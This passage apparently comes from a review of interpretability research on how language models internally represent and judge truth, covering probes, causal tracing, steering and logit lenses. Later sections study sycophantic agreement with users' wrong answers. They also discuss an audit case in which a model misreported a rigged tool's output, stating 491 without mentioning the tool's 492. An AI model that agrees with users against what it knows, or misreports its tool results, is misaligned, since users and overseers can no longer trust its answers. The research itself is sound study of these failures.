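Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the negation failures to the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four each in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. Different kinds of probe gave similar results in the more capable models, so the researchers argue that a simple probe is enough when the model represents truth consistently.

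Any AUC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low bar. Layer choice may also have affected the comparison, because Bao and colleagues read one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B they read layer 12, where the general and polarity-sensitive directions are about equally strong. A slightly later layer might have given six topics instead of four.

Truth probes also transferred better in larger versions of Llama 2, according to a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise* by a researcher who worked on *The Geometry of Truth*, an influential early study by Marks and Tegmark. The researcher suggests that larger models develop more general abstractions, and that abstractions may also become more general from layer to layer within one model. The results from Poulis and colleagues fit this suggestion for negation.

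Bao and colleagues also checked that their probes weren't creating the signal. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights, the probes' AUC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. With the trained model, probes fitted to single statements worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". On three topics they did clearly better with "and" than with "or", so the model may be worse at determining whether an "or" statement is true.

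One reason a model might represent truth is that doing so helps it predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a linear truth signal can emerge in a one-layer toy model when true statements tend to appear with other true ones and false statements with other false ones.

### The prompt and the surrounding text

Asking the model to judge a statement changes the direction along which truth is readable. Poulis and colleagues compared activations for a bare statement with those for the same statement placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions under the two prompts were almost at right angles. But probes from differently worded questions were closely aligned.

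Their control experiments suggest that the question is only partly responsible for the shift. When they kept the question but left out the word "Answer", the directions stayed close to those for the bare statement. When they replaced the question with an irrelevant sentence and kept the ending, the directions still moved, but less. Some of the shift probably arises because the activation is taken where the model is about to respond rather than at the end of the statement.

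The question also affected transfer, sometimes improving it. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation had an average AUC of 0.96 on simple facts without the question and 1.0 with it. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly without the question but reached 0.96 with it. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly for probes trained on counting. So an instruction can make the signals for different tasks more similar, but which tasks benefit depends on the model.

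Earlier sentences can also change a probe's output. Schouten and colleagues tested this with school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest day in December or June. Before the proposed answer, they placed relevant facts, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere. One probe at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, trained without such facts, gave an average probability of truth of 0.50 for answers alone. The average rose to 0.78 when the preceding facts supported the answer and fell to 0.24 when they contradicted it.

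A good truth probe should respond to relevant facts, but irrelevant text shifted this probe's output about as much. Unrelated facts had about 0.9 times the effect of relevant ones, and strings of random characters had slightly more effect than relevant facts. Training the probe on examples that included supporting facts reduced the effect of irrelevant text to a little over half that of relevant facts. A change in a truth probe's output during a conversation may therefore have nothing to do with evidence.

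The probe can also pick up what the text asserts. Whether the prompt called a supporting fact correct or incorrect affected the probe's readings more in the later layers of instruction-tuned OLMo 7B than in those of the base version. Schouten and colleagues think that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. They also moved the activations for supporting facts along the truth direction in Llama 2 13B, and the probe's reading of the final answer shifted the expected way, by at most about ten percentage points.

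### Unfamiliar wording

A probe can fail on new text even though the information is still there in another form. To check for this, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on each altered version of their data. They altered statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, and rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They used ten models and chose the layer that worked best for each combination of model and probe.

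To measure how unfamiliar the altered text was, they used perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(u) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\Big)$$

Perplexity is low when the model assigns a high probability to each token $u_i$ given the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10.

On the original simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. Typos, punctuation changes and Yoda's word order lowered the AUC roughly in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. The AUC fell about as steeply for exam questions that the model had answered correctly as for the full set. Negation did not affect the retrained non-linear probe. Together with the transfer failures, this indicates that negated statements have their own readable truth signal, and that the difficulty is in using one probe for both affirmative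 and negated statements.

Translation reduced the AUC more than the perplexity of the translated text would predict. This is surprising, because a sentence and its translation have similar activations in the middle layers. The representation of truth may depend more on language than the representations of topic and word meaning do, or machine translation errors may have made some labels wrong.

These results are less certain as evidence about what a model knows. Heavy typos can destroy the name a statement depends on, and Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes are unrealistic. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest decline when they used a small neural network as the probe. But when they asked the Llama models directly whether statements were true, the larger ones were slightly more robust. Some of the 70B model's apparent fragility may therefore come from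 the probe.

### When the task gets harder

Truth can be readable on a task even when a probe trained on a similar task fails to detect it. In Llama 3.1 8B at layer 25, a probe trained on two-city counting had an AUC of only 0.57 on five-city counting, while a probe trained on five-city counting reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained considerable information about whether the count was right, but the first probe's direction captured little of it. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three.

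The truth direction also accounts for much less of the variation among activations in harder tasks. At layer 25, it captured 17% of the variation for single city facts, but about 1% for five-city counting and 0.5% for sums with three operations.

Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether the models could do these tasks. If a model miscounts, its activations may reflect its own wrong count, and a probe with correct labels would then look weak. Harder statements are also longer, and the probes read only the last token. The results therefore can't rule out a truth signal that is spread over several tokens or that a linear probe would miss.

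### One signal or many?

The case for many truth signals comes largely from studies of answers that models wrote. Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, but on other tasks did no better than uncertainty measures based on the model's output. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) report in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that even mixtures of probes fail to transfer, probably because activations from different tasks form separate clusters. Neither result bears directly on statements that a model reads, since a model may get a sum and a film title wrong for very different reasons.

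The best evidence for a shared signal is that a probe can transfer to tasks outside its training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its accuracy was 82% on new TruthfulQA questions but 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on eight datasets from three other kinds. Accuracy rose to about 70% for Llama 2 7B and 77% for Mistral 7B. Training on ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as training on 800, so the variety of the data mattered much more than the quantity.

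These probes combine the outputs of selected attention heads from several layers, so they don't show at which depth the signal appears. They may also detect something other than truth. GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers for many datasets, and a probe could learn to recognise its style. GPT-4's style can't explain the 73% accuracy on choosing the right ending for a story, but the right ending there is the more plausible one, not a true one, so the shared signal may be partly about plausibility. Training on the test tasks as well raised one probe's average accuracy for Llama 2 7B from 69% to 79%, so much of the information it could use was task-specific.

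Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both views are right. Working mainly with layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B, they tested five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, events in fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked on the others. But they scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying:

- **Sycophantic lying.** The model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.
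- **Expectation-inverted lying.** The prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers count true statements as lies because they break that instruction.

A probe trained on the second kind scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. The labels partly explain this score, because a probe that tracked literal truth would give reversed predictions.

A single probe trained on all the data did well on everything. This result doesn't require a shared signal, although Ying and colleagues take it as proof that a general direction exists. Suppose true and false statements differ along $u_1$ in one domain and along $u_2$ in another, with the two directions at right angles. The sum $u_1 + u_2$ then classifies both domains perfectly, although the model represents the two kinds of truth separately. The general probe also gives the right label for expectation-inverted lies, where literal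 truth gives the wrong one, so its output must depend on more than whether a statement is true.

Their work also weakens an argument on the other side, that probes pointing in different directions must be reading different signals. They compare two probes with

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This equals the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test data. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another. The probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) point in almost opposite directions, with an ordinary cosine of −0.98. Yet their scores have a correlation of 0.98, because the axis on which they disagree hardly varies.

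Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. A close fit is expected, since a probe whose scores agree with a good probe's will also do well. Nearly perpendicular directions, like those Poulis and colleagues found under different prompts, are therefore weak evidence of separate signals unless transfer also fails.

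Ying and colleagues then looked directly for signals specific to one domain. They found directions that worked across all domains, removed them from the activations, and trained new probes on one domain at a time. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others. Chat training also seems to separate some signals. Probes trained on four of the truth types had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama 8B, but 0.59 in the chat version.

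The narrow directions were slightly better than the general one at steering Llama 8B. On factual questions, they raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a sum of narrow ones, and that only the narrow ones affect the output. But the questions were all factual, which favours directions learned from factual data.

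The same doubt applies to the general truth direction found by Bürger and colleagues. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether the direction was a basic feature of the model or a combination of other features that might not occur together in unfamiliar text. According to the reply, the study couldn't rule out a combination, but the direction had carried over to new topics, new types of statement and realistic lies.

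The evidence suggests that many factual statements share a truth signal, especially from the middle layers onwards, and that other signals are specific to particular tasks and situations. It doesn't show that a probe trained on simple facts works as a general lie detector. Transfer was worst for counting, multi-step arithmetic and agreeing with a mistaken user, and people often want a lie detector in these cases because they can't easily check the answer themselves.

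## Where does the model form its judgement of truth?

The evidence suggests that a model's judgement of truth forms in several places. When a model processes a simple factual statement, it gathers facts about the subject at the subject's name. A signal for whether the statement is true then appears at the end of the sentence, less than 40% of the way through the layers in the best-studied case. The model's answer forms in later layers and can contradict this signal.

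To judge the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", a model has to recall where Chicago is, compare that with Canada, and choose a word such as "FALSE". Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so recall can begin at "Chicago", but the comparison can't begin until "Canada". A probe that reads truth at one layer and position doesn't show which of these steps produced the signal.

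### Recalling the fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the recall step with causal tracing, the method that adds noise to a prompt's subject and tests which clean activations bring the answer back. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, using 1,000 facts. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the indirect effect of an activation $h_i^\ell$ is how much restoring it raises the probability of "Seattle":

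$$\mathrm{IE}(h_i^\ell) = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct word by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the subject's last token raised it by 8.7 points. Restoring activations at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, as expected so close to the output. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. With the MLPs there frozen at their corrupted values, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so the middle-layer MLPs seem to retrieve the fact.

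In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information from the prompt reaches the last position, where the model predicts the answer. For prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple), they blocked the last position from attending to chosen tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle to upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45%. Information about the relation, in this case ownership, therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

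By that point, the subject's activation holds far more than the answer. Geva and colleagues projected it onto the vocabulary and compared the top 50 tokens with Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, nearly half of the tokens matched, including "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark" for Iron Man. Early MLPs had added most of this information, and in about 70% of predictions, attention in the upper layers then extracted the answer.

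Both studies had the model complete sentences rather than judge statements. If the model recalls facts the same way in both tasks, it already has facts about Chicago available when it reaches "Canada".

### Where a fact sits and where to change it

Meng and colleagues also used their result to edit facts. Their method, ROME, treats an MLP's second matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. It makes a small change to $W$ so that

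$$\hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

where $k_*$ represents the Space Needle and $v_*$ is a value that leads the model to answer "Paris". One would expect such edits to work best at the layers where causal tracing locates the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the tracing effect at a layer doesn't predict how well an edit there will succeed. They compared the two for 652 facts known to GPT-J. At layer 6, the usual layer for editing this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

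This may be partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points with any of four editing methods, even on related tasks such as erasing a fact, where success varied more.

Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact, while editing shows where a change can override it, and one edited layer can apparently outweigh what several others contribute. Similarly, if steering at some layer reverses a model's judgement of truth, later layers must respond to the change, but the model need not have formed that judgement there.

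### Comparing the fact with the statement

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for the comparison itself in Llama 2. Their prompt gives two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A matching prompt replaces Chicago with Toronto, which makes the statement true. They patched activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one at a time, and measured

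$$\log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE})$$

In Llama 2 13B, patching had a clear effect at only a few positions. Activations at the city's name probably represent the city. Activations at the end of the prompt already encode the answer, since the unembedding matrix turns them into words like "true". A third group lies between these, at the statement's last word and its full stop, and extends as deep as layer 15 of 40. Marks and Tegmark propose that this group stores whether the statement is true, because the model has processed the whole statement by then but doesn't yet have to output an answer.

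Patching alone can't establish that the activation at the full stop holds a judgement of truth. It might just pass on the city's name, and replacing Chicago with Toronto would then change the answer too. Marks and Tegmark therefore tried to reverse the model's true-or-false answer with truth directions computed from other statements. They took some directions from logistic regression probes and calculated others as the difference between the average activations of true and false statements.

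They tested these on claims about Spanish words, such as that "fruta" means "goat". They added the direction at the end of each false claim and subtracted it at the end of each true one. If $D$ is the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$, the effect on false claims is

$$\frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means the model called false claims true as confidently as it called true claims true. The table shows results for Llama 2 13B.

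| Text used to find the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| City statements | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| City statements and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| City statements and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 |
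| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text, no factual claims | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text, no factual claims | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A direction learned from statements about cities can flip the model's true-or-false judgements about Spanish vocabulary, so it must encode more than a city's name. The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their effects on the model differed greatly. Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates true from false statements, so its direction may tilt away from the truth direction to avoid an overlapping feature. This tilt helps the probe classify statements but makes it a worse guide to what the model uses. In Llama 2 70B, the gap between the methods was much smaller.

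The direction in the last row of the table came from text whose final word was either likely or unlikely, yet it still moved verdicts more than halfway. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 among the Spanish claims, so some of the steering may work through plausibility. But plausibility can't explain everything, because true negated city statements tend to be less probable than false ones, and probes trained on likely text did worse than chance on data of that kind.

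True and false statements also separated in the activations when the prompt didn't include a request for a verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison anyway. The location of the stored result is less consistent. Llama 2 70B stored it at the full stop for statements about cities but not for the Spanish claims.

### How a comparison could produce a truth direction

Ravfogel and colleagues show, step by step, how such a comparison could work in their one-layer model. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Either both attributes are correct or both are random. A model that can tell whether the first pair is correct knows how far to trust its memory when it predicts the last token. If a fraction $\rho$ of examples is true and there are very many attributes, this knowledge lowers the average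 loss by

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The saving is 1 bit when half the examples are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Let $e_x$ be the input vector for subject $x$, $u_y$ the direction that raises the score of attribute $y$, $g(x)$ the correct attribute for $x$, and $s(y)$ the subject that $y$ belongs to. In a simplified version with fixed attention, the trained value matrix $W$ does roughly this:

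$$We_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad We_y = \alpha_2 e_{s(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

All the coefficients are positive. "France" subtracts the vector for France and adds a prediction of Paris, while "Paris" adds France and subtracts Paris. In a true pair, the two contributions largely cancel, but in "France Tokyo" four terms remain: minus France, plus Japan, plus Paris, minus Tokyo. A false pair therefore produces a longer vector than a true one.

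A linear probe can't detect length directly, but the model's normalisation step rescales each vector to a fixed length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction. Suppose every example also has a shared component of length 1. If the pair's contributions cancel completely, the shared component is the whole vector and stays at length 1. If they leave four perpendicular terms of length 1, the total length is $\sqrt{5}$, and rescaling to length 1 shrinks the shared component to about 0.45. The same rescaling makes the model more confident about the next attribute after a true pair. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear boundary separates true pairs from false ones in this model.

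A version of the model that learned all its weights memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on simple English facts learned in the same order.

Llama 3 8B behaved as the theory predicts in two respects. The right answer to a factual prompt was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences at layer 11 of 32 tended to make the right answer more likely again. Neither result shows that Llama compares by cancellation, and Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as only one possibility. In their toy data, "true" means only that an attribute usually follows its subject, so the toy model can't separate truth from frequency.

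### Steering written answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make models write more truthful answers. They fitted a probe to every attention head in LLaMA 7B, using 5,918 pairs of questions and answers from TruthfulQA. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best, in layer 14 of 32, reached 83.3%. As the model writes, the method shifts the output $x$ of the best heads at every token:

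$$x' = x + \alpha\sigma\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the head's truth direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Steering Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, raised its share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. But a model can also score well on truthfulness by replying "I have no comment", and Li and colleagues found that stronger steering made answers less helpful.

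They also report that LLaMA 7B's probes were 40 percentage points more accurate than its own answers, and interpret this as a gap between the model's knowledge and the answers it generates. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because a probe only has to classify finished answers as true or false, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy, while the model has to generate an answer.

### Do late layers override the truth?

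In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found that a model's middle layers were sometimes more accurate than its output. They gave models classification examples with consistently wrong labels, such as vegetables labelled "sport", and applied the logit lens at every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and wrong labels. From a certain depth (layers 13 to 14 of 28 in GPT-J), it rose with correct labels and fell with wrong ones.

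Removing everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy from 37% to 48% when the examples in its prompt had wrong labels. Removing only the attention heads after that layer worked equally well, but removing only the MLPs made almost no difference. Some of these heads look up the labels of earlier examples from the same class and copy them. Removing five of them closed 38.9% of the gap in accuracy between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong ones.

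The override occurs, but its effect is often small. Removing the late layers improved GPT-2 XL by less than 3 percentage points and GPT-NeoX by less than 1. Even GPT-J's 48% is well below the 66% it reached with correct labels, so the late layers were not overriding a full set of correct answers in the middle layers.

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, start from the opposite assumption, that facts become clearer in late layers. In their example about the capital of Washington state, "Seattle" is about equally probable at every layer, while the correct "Olympia" gains probability only in the higher ones. Their method favours tokens that gain probability with depth, scoring each token $t$ by

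$$\log\frac{q_N(t)}{q_M(t)}$$

where $q_N$ is the final prediction and $q_M$ is the logit-lens prediction at whichever earlier candidate layer differs from it most. Only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability are eligible. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 26.9% to 40.8% for LLaMA 7B and from 34.8% to 49.2% for the 65B model. On the version that asks for the single best option, the three larger models changed by about 1 point or less.

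These findings are compatible if late attention layers simply retrieve information from earlier in the text. Geva and colleagues found that these layers retrieve correct facts from a subject's activation, whereas in Halawi and colleagues' prompts, the labels available to copy are wrong. Whether late layers make an answer more truthful would then depend on the information they retrieve, not on their depth.

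### When the user states a wrong opinion

Later studies looked at sycophancy, which is closer to how people use chatbots. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed the user's answer pulling ahead at layers 16 to 19, which Wang and colleagues describe as late layers overriding learned knowledge. But in their results, the correct answer never gained a strong lead when the prompt included an opinion, so the late layers had little to override.

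*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The researchers took questions that the same model answered correctly and changed its answer either by adding a wrong opinion or by swapping the letters of two options, so that the correct answer moved from D to B, for example. They then replaced the last token's activation with the one from the original question. This began to restore the original answer at around layer 12 when they had added an opinion, but only from layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer, when they had swapped the letters.

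The opinion therefore reaches the last token before the model has retrieved an answer, and it biases the retrieval. The logit lens showed no sign of it until after layer 16, because the opinion was not yet in a form that raises the score of any answer. Removing a few of the attention heads that carry the opinion eliminated most of the model's agreement with it and barely affected accuracy on the original questions, though in two other models it was spread over more heads.

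When the user challenges a correct answer without adding any information, asking only "Are you sure?", a separate set of attention heads suppresses that answer and promotes another, which is closer to an override.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that in twelve open-weight models, the attention heads that detect a false statement also drive agreement with it. The paper concludes that these models detect the user's mistake and agree anyway. This can be true even if the correct answer never ranks first, because detecting that a claim is false and retrieving the right alternative are different steps.

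Wrong answers may also form early without any pressure from a user. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examines cases where a model answers correctly from an audio clip but wrongly from its own written caption of the clip. Given the caption, the model typically settled on a plausible wrong concept at about the depth where correct answers first appear, and never revised it.

### Reporting 491 when the tool returned 492

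In a case from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6, the model gave a correct answer but misreported where it came from. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer is 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although the system prompt told it to report results accurately.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to describe the activations in text. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool, and later attended back to that number instead of the tool's result. The descriptions also mentioned deception and an awareness of being wrong, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think that the model registered the mismatch as it answered and had not planned to deceive.

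They checked the first part with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for "ends with 91" was active on the original problem, before the tool call, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, but the "ends with 91" feature contributed more.

The graph supports the claim that the model used its own earlier calculation, but it doesn't test the claim about deception. By the time the model writes 491, the text already contains 492, so a verbalizer could detect the mismatch just by recovering the text. The evidence is also a single transcript, from a method whose specific claims are often false.

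### What lenses and verbalizers add to probes

A truth probe would have been little help in the 491 case. The number is correct as arithmetic but false as a report of the tool's output, and a reader can't tell from a single score which of these it refers to. The descriptions named both numbers and suggested where the answer came from, which gave the researchers something specific to check. The advantage of descriptions over probes is less clear on plain true-or-false questions, since activation oracles have not clearly beaten linear probes on narrow tasks.

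Lenses can help distinguish a stored judgement from a chosen answer. Halawi and colleagues argue that a correct lens reading means more than a correct probe reading, because it shows that the answer lies along a direction the model turns into words. But this stricter test can miss information the model is already using. The opinion at layer 12 was already influencing the answer while the logit lens showed nothing.

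*Not Just RLHF* (2026) combines the two tools to study answers under pressure. It uses the lens to find the first layer at which the wrong answer leads, and a probe trained on unpressured runs to test whether the signal for the correct answer is still there. On four-option questions, probe accuracy falling towards 25%, the chance level, means that the signal has faded, while accuracy below 25% means that the activation now points to a wrong answer.

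The Jacobian lens might miss simple judgements of truth. In the ablations by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude could still answer multiple-choice knowledge questions without the J-space, though it did worse on trivia. If some one-step recall can bypass the J-space, perhaps a comparison based on that recall can too. The model could then detect an error without "false" appearing in the readout. This is an inference, because the experiments measured answers, not where judgements form.
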